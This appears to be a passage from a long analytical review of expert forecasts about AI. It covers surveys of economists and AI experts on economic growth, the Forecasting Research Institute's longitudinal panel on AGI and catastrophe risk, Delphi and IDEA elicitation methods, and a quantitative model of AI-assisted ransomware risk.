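| Disagreement about the pace | Between scenarios, between forecasters | 11% | 0.3% |

More than four-fifths of the variance in economists' forecasts comes from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. In the part that reflects disagreement, views on AI's effects account for about 54 times as much variance as views on its pace. The pattern is similar among AI experts, with effects accounting for 14.3% of the variance and pace for 0.5%. For economists' forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, these shares are 39.7% and 0.2%.

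### Is the dispute about AI or about economics?

These results contradict an earlier analysis by the economist Tom Cunningham. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), he compared published forecasts by AI insiders with those by economists and institutions. Almost all the economists expected AI to add less than 3 points a year to growth, while some insiders expected as much as 30. Cunningham concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, the two camps would mostly agree about the economy if they agreed about how capable AI will be.

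Published forecasts give this some support. Cunningham (2025) argues in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* that the leading academic forecasts in effect assume that AI will not improve. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, based on the tasks AI could already affect. Another well-known estimate, of 0.5 to 1.3 points, was based on the tasks GPT-4 could do with additional software. Comparing these figures with an insider's 30% means comparing answers to different questions, as happened when Ben read "ever" as "by 2050".

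Karger and colleagues' survey avoids that problem by giving everyone the same scenarios, but the 0.3% is much weaker evidence against Cunningham than it looks. The variance between scenarios depends on the average probability of rapid progress, P, and on how much growth it would add:

variance between scenarios = P × (1 − P) × gap²

For economists this is 5.1% of the total variance, which implies a gap of only about 1 point. Disagreement about the pace is one part of that share, so it cannot exceed 5.1%. It would reach 5.1% if one economist in seven were certain of rapid progress and the rest were certain that it would not happen, which would keep P at 14%. Even then, it would be less than a third of the 16.1% for disagreement about effects.

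The formula also squares the gap. If economists expected rapid progress to add a little over 7 points to growth instead of 1, disagreement about the pace would match disagreement about effects, even if nobody changed their probabilities. The result therefore depends on the economists' shared belief that even very capable AI would add little to growth. Many AI insiders reject that belief, but because all the economists share it, it adds nothing to the disagreement among them. Pooling economists with the AI experts in the survey hardly changes the result, giving 15.5% and 0.4%, though few of those experts expected growth near 30%.

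The 16.1% also includes disagreements that have little to do with AI. About two-thirds of it comes from the merged slow and moderate scenario, where economists may differ about immigration or trade as well as technology. Merging those scenarios also counts some disagreement about the pace of AI progress as disagreement about its effects, because an economist who expects slow progress will give lower growth for the merged scenario than one who expects moderate progress. The spread of the answers suggests that correcting this would reclassify only 1 or 2 percentage points of the variance, so disagreement about effects would still be much larger than disagreement about pace.

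### Who answered, and what they pictured

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of famous economists, such as Nobel laureates. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers by experience and continent, which changed the results little. They did not reweight the AI experts' answers, and they acknowledge that the sample may leave out people in the industry with the most extreme views. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have drawn everyone's forecasts towards past growth rates.

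Respondents may have pictured different things under the same label. Someone who accepts the rapid scenario can imagine AI that barely meets the description or far exceeds it. The scenario also combines software with robots, and respondents who departed from the description most often assumed faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues think the problem is small because these departures were consistent. The problem is harder to dismiss for 2050, because the scenarios stop in 2030 and respondents had to imagine the next 20 years of AI development themselves. If one respondent expects AI to keep improving after 2030 and another expects it to stall, the calculation counts their disagreement about AI as a disagreement about economics.

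Some respondents also contradicted themselves. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects growth of 6% if it comes and 1% if it does not. The difference between the scenarios alone implies a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so an overall forecast with a standard deviation of 1 point would contradict those answers. Karger and colleagues report that 11% to 21% of economists' distributions were incoherent in this way, depending on the question, although their detailed results show about 6% to 16%. They excluded such answers from the calculation, which for growth to 2030 removed 7% of the economists' answers, 22% of the AI experts' and 38% of the public's.

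Removing the contradictory answers probably skews the results, because people who think rapid progress is likely and expect it to have large effects can most easily contradict themselves in this way. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% in the pooled distributions, so a forecast of 30% counted as 10%. Both steps probably make the pace of progress look less important. The effect on the economists' results for 2030 is likely to be small, since few of their answers were removed and they seldom expected such high growth, but it could be larger for the AI experts.

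The best evidence against Cunningham, which does not depend on the variance calculation, is that economists and AI experts forecast different growth rates for the same rapid scenario. Their median forecasts for 2050 were 3.5% and 5.3%. A standing panel that answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026 showed a similar gap, with medians of 4.0% and 6.0%. The panel's economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, twice the figure in the main survey, yet their median growth forecast for 2030 was also 2.5%.

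Some economists also accept the insiders' account of AI but reject their growth forecasts. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that the explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way and will continue. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a baseline. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested growth of 10–15%. Moll and Imas disagree with him about how quickly new abilities turn into measured output.

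Many economists explain the slow response with "weak links", steps in production that delay everything else. If AI instantly completes half the work on a project and the other half takes as long as before, the project finishes only twice as fast. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the dispute to this idea. A model based on it, by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, implies that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

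Weak links also make Cunningham's distinction harder to apply. An optimist can reply that AI and robots will eventually do the remaining half too, in which case the disagreement is again about what AI will be able to do. But if that half depends on getting a building permit or on a customer who insists on dealing with a person, better AI may not help. The survey's three scenarios can't distinguish between these cases because none specifies which tasks would remain.

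### Weak arguments and strong starting beliefs

Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) offers a different explanation. The magazine published the essay under its own name, but the author is almost certainly the economist Matt Clancy. The author, a self-described sceptic about explosive growth, recalls taking part in the magazine's 2023 debate on the subject, *The Great Inflection?*, which was between Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu. Besiroglu has since co-written a review that gives explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

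Clancy starts by observing that years of debate have changed few minds. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts ended further apart on explosive growth than they began, and the adversarial collaboration on AI risk did little to bring the two sides together. Clancy thinks this is because the arguments on both sides are weak, and weak evidence should not change anyone's mind much. If so, people's views on AI and growth depend mainly on beliefs they have formed over a lifetime, almost none of which they spent considering evidence about AI.

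One of the essay's examples is Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth passes 20% and heads towards infinity under some assumptions but continues much as before under others. Readers who already believe one set of assumptions will find the matching result plausible, and the model gives those who believe the other set little reason to switch.

Under Bayes' rule, two people can accept the same evidence and end up further apart. Suppose one gives explosive growth a 2% chance and the other gives it 20%, and both accept an argument with a likelihood ratio of 2. Their probabilities rise to 3.9% and 33%, which widens the gap from 18 to 29 percentage points. An argument strong enough to bring the first person to 20% would take the second to 75%. Because shared evidence leaves the ratio between their odds unchanged, only very strong evidence would bring their probabilities close together, by pushing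 both towards certainty.

If the available arguments are weak, people should be unsure of their own forecasts. This fits one survey result well, since most of the variance came from individual uncertainty. Under rapid progress, the economists' median 10th and 90th percentiles for growth in 2050 were 1.0% and 7.0%.

The account also risks circularity, as Asterisk acknowledges, because if a strong argument is defined as one that changes minds, any argument that changes none is weak by definition. Ben excludes theoretical arguments, so even a strong one would not move him. A failure to persuade people therefore cannot show whether the arguments are weak or the audience does not accept arguments of that kind. Clancy's examination of the models is better evidence, but someone who trusts growth theory more might find the same models informative.

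Others think better evidence is already available. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the range of growth forecasts to three assumptions, each of which leads to predictions that researchers can test now. If that is right, the two camps could agree on the tests in advance, as in an adversarial collaboration, instead of waiting until 2050. But even successful tests would change minds only if both sides accepted early data as a guide to much more capable AI.

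*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* challenges the assumption that a demand for solid evidence favours the sceptics. Its author shares the instinct to distrust hunches and long chains of argument, and used to think that this supported long timelines for transformative AI. The author is no longer sure, because researchers can now measure trends in AI progress, so the same standard of evidence could lead to a different conclusion than it did five or ten years ago. This argument is stronger for AI's abilities than for economic growth, where the longest and best-measured trend is still the steady growth that economists cite.

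### What the Clark Center asked economists

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls panels of prominent economists. In 2025 it asked them whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, most agreed on the direction of AI's effect on productivity but were uncertain about its size.

By September 2026, warnings from current and former Anthropic employees had brought the risk of human extinction into the news. In the Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), the columnist Duncan Weldon mentioned these warnings but quickly turned to financial dangers. He noted that cynics could see why AI companies might exaggerate the power of their technology before selling shares to the public. This objection challenges the credibility of the people giving the warnings but doesn't address whether their argument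 is sound.

The column was mainly about the concern that AI investment had grown large enough for its collapse to threaten the wider economy. The biggest technology companies were on course to invest about $800 billion in 2026. Goldman Sachs expected AI investment to rise from 1.8% of American GDP that year to 2.8% in 2028, which it considered normal for a major new technology because earlier booms had peaked at 2–5%. The Clark Center asked its economists how worrying this was. Economists can approach that question with data on railways and the internet, but we cannot infer from their answers what probability they would give to extinction.

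## A standing panel in which disciplines barely differ

Economists and AI experts gave different growth forecasts once they assumed rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute has found much smaller differences between disciplines in a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel's surveys began in June 2025, and the first results were published that November. About once a month, the institute asks the same people five or six questions about AI and has them explain their answers in writing. It plans to continue for at least three years and to repeat some questions every year, which will show who changes their mind.

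### Recruiting and scoring the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three survey waves: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

The institute wanted experts policymakers would be likely to consult. It drew up lists of highly cited researchers, contributors to leading AI models, staff of well-funded AI companies, economists who study technology, and researchers at policy institutes. It also asked invitees to recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

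About 7% of the people on the lists took part, and only 3.5% of those from industry. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those first invited, while employees of the leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues therefore reweighted the answers to match the original list on these and other characteristics, and gave each discipline a quarter of the total weight. This barely changed the results. Reweighting can correct for having too few laboratory employees, but not for any difference in outlook between the employees who joined and those who declined.

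Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and the institute also offers prizes for accuracy and for good explanations. For most quantities, panellists give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. The penalty for each is

penalty = q × (outcome − forecast) if the outcome is higher than the forecast

penalty = (1 − q) × (forecast − outcome) if the outcome is lower

where q is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. For the 25th percentile, a forecast that is too high by some amount costs three times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. Panellists therefore do best, on average, by choosing a figure that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. For yes-or-no events, the institute uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not). Where no good data will exist, it will ask the panel for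 its best estimate of the true answer on the closing date and score the earlier forecasts against that.

A group's published forecast is normally the weighted median of its members' medians. Panellists don't debate each other, because months of argument in the 2022 tournament resolved little.

### Disagreement within disciplines

Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of disciplines on 68 forecasts for which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. They call this similar to chance, which would produce about 20. The extra 12 would be surprising if the comparisons were independent, but many involve the same people forecasting the same quantity for different years.

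Each comparison is a weak test by itself. If two disciplines with 70 members each differed as much as experts and the public did on average, the test would detect the difference a little over a third of the time, by a rough calculation. But if every pair of disciplines differed by that much, about 150 of the 408 comparisons would have been significant. The result is therefore good evidence against large, general differences between disciplines, though the tests could have missed a difference on one topic.

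Economic effects may be such a topic. Murphy and colleagues left out questions such as future employment, where faster AI progress could raise or lower the answer. In the first three waves, they also did not ask for forecasts under fixed scenarios of AI progress, where economists and AI experts had disagreed about growth. The industry group may not represent people at the leading laboratories. Only 20 of its members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and several panellists skip questions on which they have inside information.

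Individual experts still disagreed widely. Murphy and colleagues combined the experts' distributions with a linear pool and attributed 49% of the variance to individual experts' uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between them. In the institute's survey on economic growth, individual uncertainty had accounted for more than four-fifths of the variance in economists' forecasts to 2030. One possible reason is that growth has a long, stable record to base forecasts on, whereas the use of AI at work does not.

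The median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 30% or less, and another quarter said at least 81%. Two computer scientists chosen at random could easily disagree about this, as could a computer scientist and an economist.

Superforecasters differed from experts somewhat more than the disciplines differed from one another. They predicted significantly less progress than experts on 26% of the forecasts and more on 4%. The median superforecaster expected driverless cars to provide 8% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert expected 20%. The middle half of superforecasters' answers ran from 3% to 25% and that of experts' from 10% to 40%, so the groups overlapped considerably even on this question.

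Agreement between disciplines is also no guarantee of accuracy. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. (A reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15.)

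### AGI and catastrophe in the 2026 waves

In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave about how important AI will be by 2040. The scale compares AI with earlier technologies. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 10 an event on the scale of the rise of humans. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who took part both times. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the two groups. The public's average hardly changed, rising from 7.18 to 7.25.

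The institute also asked when most of the panel's members would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100, and the superforecasters' figure was also 80%. The median dates, if it happened, were 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

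The date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. An expert who held both median views would give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. Even assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert was very uncertain about when, giving a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

In May and June 2026, the institute devoted the ninth wave to AI's dangers. The next table brings together forecasts from several waves.

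| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of newly approved US drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Year in which AI achieves 80% success on software tasks that take an expert eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

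The superforecasters were slightly more likely than the experts to expect such a harmful event. Both groups thought that if it happened at all, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

The Forecasting Research Institute then asked about a far larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panellists gave separate forecasts for slow AI progress to 2030, in which AI is a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these expert medians.

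| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of the risk of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | about 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

With rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute says rapid progress raises the risk from AI about fivefold. That is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Cybercrime losses, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025, would be only about 50% higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Experts therefore expect the pace of AI progress to affect rare disasters much more than a harm that is already common.

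The Forecasting Research Institute's written summary gives only the experts' medians for mass death, so readers cannot tell from it whether the 2022 gap between experts and superforecasters has returned. Answers to the question about smaller disasters show that superforecasters don't doubt that AI will cause serious harm. If they still give mass death a much lower probability than experts do, the disagreement must be about how a disaster could grow from 50 deaths to more than 800 million. The two groups may disagree about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose safeguards before anything on that scale could happen, as some panellists expected in their explanations.

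Experts and superforecasters may also disagree about how much difference very capable AI would make. The tenth wave, in June and July 2026, covered AI's benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The superforecasters expected a smaller difference between the scenarios. This fits the 2022 results, in which most of the gap between the two groups' extinction forecasts remained even when both assumed that AGI had arrived.

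### Why the earlier gaps did not reappear

The subject of the panel's questions probably explains the small differences between disciplines better than the dates do. Most of the early questions ran only to 2030 or 2040, but in 2022 the relative gap over extinction from AI was much wider for 2030 than for 2100. The two groups had often agreed about the near term in 2022, so their broad agreement about investment and electricity use does not contradict the earlier result.

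Clearer questions do not explain much either, because the 2022 tournament had already used the same definition of a catastrophe. The panel has also had its own problems with wording. The institute dropped a question about AI in schools because panellists had interpreted it in opposite ways. It also reported that the average expert gave rapid progress by 2030 a 23% chance, when it had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that these are different questions. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 23%, while giving no chance to a majority choosing it. The institute has since corrected its description.

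Broader recruitment probably explains more. The AI experts of 2022, many of whom had links to effective altruism, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. The panel's median expert gave a lower figure even for rapid progress, and the 2% for slow progress is close to the superforecasters' 2022 figure of 2.13%. This pattern would fit if the 2022 recruits were unusually worried, but four years of AI development may also have changed people's views. The institute could test this by comparing the answers of panellists with and without ties to effective altruism on the catastrophe questions. Murphy and colleagues found that giving panellists with those ties less weight made no meaningful difference in the first three waves, but those waves did not ask about catastrophe.

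Visible progress in AI has also brought the groups closer together. Superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's importance by almost twice as much as experts did, and they now expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks two years earlier than the experts do. But this cannot explain why the four disciplines already agreed in 2025.

The remaining possibility is that discipline is the wrong way to group the experts. The 2023 collaboration had a large gap because its organisers chose people with opposing views. In the 2022 tournament, individual answers about extinction from AI differed far more than the two groups' medians did. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* puts the 5th and 95th percentiles of the forecasts at less than one in a million and 37%. In the panel, too, half of the variance lies between people, and very little of it seems to follow their professions. Murphy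 and colleagues plan to look for "schools of thought" by grouping panellists according to their answers. If those groups also differ in the kinds of evidence they trust, they would be a better guide to the dispute than profession.

### What the written reasons add

In the first three waves alone, experts and superforecasters wrote more than 600,000 words of explanation. These explanations are useful because they show the different reasons behind similar forecasts. For example, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. Among those who gave low forecasts, a mathematician wrote that current AI did not seem capable of such creative work "at all". Others relied on a base rate, since mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Many also pointed out that the Clay Mathematics Institute,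 which awards the prize, waits at least two years after a solution is published, so an official award by 2027 was almost impossible however good AI became.

A proof by AI counts against the mathematician's reason for doubt, but not against the point about the prize rules. Anyone who scores the forecasts without reading the explanations will miss this difference.

The panellists also disagreed about whose testimony to trust. Those with high forecasts often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Those with low forecasts mostly ignored or dismissed it, and one quoted the Clay Institute's president, who thought AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Panellists with high forecasts mostly either did not discuss the base rate or argued that AI had made it irrelevant. So the panellists disagree about what counts as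 evidence, even though the disciplines' forecasts are similar. Murphy and colleagues do not report how often each discipline used each kind of argument, so economists and computer scientists may have reached similar forecasts for different reasons.

The explanations in the fourth wave showed this kind of agreement among individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some panellists attributed the high valuations of AI companies and the rapid building of data centres to a bubble, while others thought that AI agents would greatly increase companies' revenues without a larger workforce. A panellist from each group could give the same valuation for next year but expect opposite outcomes afterwards.

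Panellists can also agree about when something will happen but not about what it would mean. In the fifth wave they considered ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems' forecasts with forecasts superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment, a company whose business depends on superforecasters' reputation, complained that the institute's blog post had left out an important passage from the full report. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recounts that many panellists thought AI did well on questions with plentiful data, such as weather and sport, but struggled with geopolitics. Others thought that comparing new systems with a fixed human score from 2024 gave AI an unfair advantage. If AI won on the test, that would settle the forecasting question, but these panellists would still not accept it as proof that AI forecasts better than people.

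## Delphi panels and risk models for AI

In a Delphi study, experts answer alone, like the members of the standing panel, but between rounds they read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed the method in the 1950s for questions that no experiment could answer.

### Two ways for experts to compare notes

In the first round of a Delphi study, each expert privately gives an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator removes the names, summarises the answers, including the arguments for unusually high or low ones, and sends the summary to everyone. The experts then answer again, sometimes for several rounds. Because the experts don't know who said what, a famous professor has less influence and people can change their minds without embarrassment. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) report in *Scalable Delphi* that three rounds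 typically take three to four months.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi in which the experts also talk to each other. Each expert first investigates the question alone and gives four figures: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. A facilitator then leads a discussion, the experts privately estimate again, and an analyst combines the results.

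In a Delphi study, an expert with an outlying view depends on the facilitator to notice their argument and summarise it fairly. In an IDEA discussion, these experts can defend their own arguments, though a confident speaker can also win support for a weak one. IDEA doesn't require agreement, so the average still includes the estimates of experts who remain unconvinced. Some Delphi studies continue until the panel reaches a set level of agreement, which puts more pressure on the last dissenters.

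Agreement can also grow without any new evidence. Suppose five experts answer 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 40%, and each then moves halfway towards the average of 10%, giving 5.5%, 6%, 6.5%, 7% and 25%. The spread has halved and the average is still 10%, although nobody has offered an argument. Moving towards the group makes sense for an expert who thinks the others have seen more evidence, but less sense when everyone has read the same papers. If Ben moved from 3% to 13%, he might have found a reason to trust Ana's argument, or he might have disliked being the odd one out. A reader could tell which only if Ben gave candid written reasons.

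### What 272 experts thought of 24 risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025 to compare 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job, such as AI research or policy, or at least three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. About 20% of the people invited accepted, and other experts volunteered through a public form. Nearly half worked at universities and 4% at leading AI companies. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

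For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, with no new measures against AI risks, and again for one in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Between rounds they saw charts of the panel's answers and anonymous comments. They also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable different groups and industries were, and who was responsible for dealing with each risk.

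The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

| Risk | Experts in this area | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Mean chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval for the mean |
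|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The severity scores are too close to support a ranking within the top five. The chances of catastrophe are averages of the experts' answers (linear pools), so they depend heavily on the highest answers. The intervals describe uncertainty about the average, and individual experts differed far more. For dangerous capabilities, the width of the interval suggests that the answers had a standard deviation of roughly 26 percentage points. Since the average was 21.5%, many answers must have been well below it and some far above.

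Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks without historical precedents, such as AI systems pursuing their own goals. They write that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" these disagreements, and suggest trying adversarial collaboration.

In the business-as-usual scenario, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Even with pragmatic measures, all 24 had at least a 5% chance. These figures are much higher than the standing panel's median forecasts for 2030, which were 1% or less, but that panel was forecasting a much worse outcome, the death of a tenth of humanity. The Delphi study defined an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than 1 million people, cost at least $100 billion, or did comparable damage to democracy, privacy or several other things.

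Treating $100 billion and 1 million deaths as equally bad values a life at $100,000, whereas American regulators typically use more than $10 million. An expert who expects an expensive wave of cybercrime and one who expects a deadly pandemic could therefore both put 20 points on "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent and that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm.

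The written comments show some of the differences in judgment that the averages hide. One expert discussed a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some groups of patients, who miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The expert asked whether all those deaths count as harm, or only those beyond what the most plausible alternative would cause. Two people who agree on every medical fact could still give different ratings because they answer this question differently. Another expert argued that users should bear more responsibility than developers, since a knife-maker held responsible for stabbings would end up making only blunt knives. More data on AI would not settle disagreement over that argument, because it is about values.

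For vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as at least 90% of answers lying within one point of the median, with a majority on the median itself. (The article gives that majority as more than 60% in one place and more than 50% in another.) The panel reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The rule explains part of this difference, because a median at the top of the scale means that at least half the answers are there, while a median in the middle can occur with far fewer answers on it.

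### A different panel for each risk

Experts rated the severity only of risks they claimed to know about. This may help keep them within the limits of their evidence, but it also gave each risk a different panel. Thirty-four experts rated environmental harm, and 163 rated lack of transparency in AI systems.

This can distort comparisons between risks. Suppose that safety researchers give every AI risk a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and ethicists give every one 5%. If safety researchers make up 80% of the panel on dangerous capabilities and 20% of the panel on discrimination, with ethicists making up the rest, the average estimates are 17% and 8%. Dangerous capabilities then appear about twice as likely as discrimination to cause a catastrophe, although every expert considers the two equally likely to do so.

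People may also specialise in a risk because they think it is serious. Saeri and colleagues note that experts may be particularly worried about their own areas. All 272 experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most, which allows a partial check. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. But competitive dynamics and false information, both in the top five for severity, were not in the top five for concern. Overreliance on AI was eighth for concern and only 20th for severity. These mismatches are a reason to distrust small differences between risks, though they don't prove that the choice of raters distorted the severity ranking, because the two questions measure different things.

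A better check would compare two risks using only the answers of experts who rated both, which would show whether the same people consider one worse than the other. The average expert claimed knowledge of about eight of the 24 areas, so many people rated both risks in any given pair. The data are public, so anyone could do this. The comparison between the two scenarios already works this way, because the same experts rated each risk in both. They thought pragmatic measures would lower the chance of catastrophe to 12% for dangerous capabilities and 7% for competitive dynamics, though each expert had to imagine what those measures would be.

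### Splitting a cyberattack into ten estimates

A question such as "how likely is a catastrophe from cyberattacks?" combines many smaller ones. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose estimating the smaller questions separately and argue that numbers make it easier to find where people disagree. The group, led by the research organisation SaferAI, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each one,

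expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An attack has several steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, so its probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities for each step. Experts estimate each step's probability assuming the previous step has succeeded.

To obtain the estimates in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts with established records or experience of similar studies, and nine agreed to take part. Because the work is slow, the experts covered only one of the nine attacks, in which criminals lock a small or medium-sized company's files, steal its data and demand a ransom.

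The experts first saw an estimate of each factor for attackers without useful help from AI. They then considered AI systems of increasing ability, each defined by the hardest benchmark task it could solve. The tasks came from two benchmarks: Cybench, which consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. For example, an expert might assume that attackers had an AI able to solve a particular puzzle, then estimate how often they would break into the network. With ten factors and five levels of ability, each expert had 50 estimates to make. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters led the discussion between the two rounds.

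To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. This keeps each expert's assumptions together, which avoids the distortion in the earlier example of pooled premises.

The experts disagreed most about the number of attackers, how often they attack and how much damage they do. This disagreement grew as the assumed AI became more capable, while disagreement about the chance of success stayed about the same, partly because probabilities have an upper limit. AI can at most double the success rate of a step that already succeeds half the time, but it could multiply the number of attackers by ten or more. The number of attackers also depends on what criminals want and how the police respond, and a benchmark of hacking puzzles contains little evidence about either.

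Some answers made little sense. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attacks was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting estimate. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group's average, as they might if they took disagreement as a sign that they could be wrong. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation may indicate overconfidence, but an expert with a good reason to reject the majority's evidence would also have one.

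The experts' answers moved closer together in the second round. Lorenz and Fritz later analysed the experts' written reasons and found that the spread had shrunk by about a quarter on one measure, although the experts rarely mentioned the group's average as a reason. The written reasons don't show whether the discussion persuaded the experts or they moved towards the average without saying so.

### Does splitting the question split the dispute?

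The same nine cybersecurity specialists estimated all ten factors, but a model like this could let each discipline judge only what its evidence covers. Criminologists could estimate the number of attackers, insurers the damage, security engineers the chance of success, and machine-learning researchers what a benchmark score implies. Dividing the work this way would mean multiplying one person's figures by another's, which works only if they have the same attackers and the same AI in mind.

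Some of the dispute also shifts to the model's design. Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that have been common in the past and excluded those for which they expected AI to make little difference. Favouring common attacks follows a forecaster's standard of evidence, but it leaves out the unprecedented attacks that worry many safety researchers. A sceptic would object that excluding attacks AI would hardly affect could make AI's overall effect look larger than it is. The model also assumes that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI, and it has no separate factor for defenders using AI to improve security. An economist who expects companies to respond to rising losses could express this only by adjusting other figures, and readers would not see the reason.

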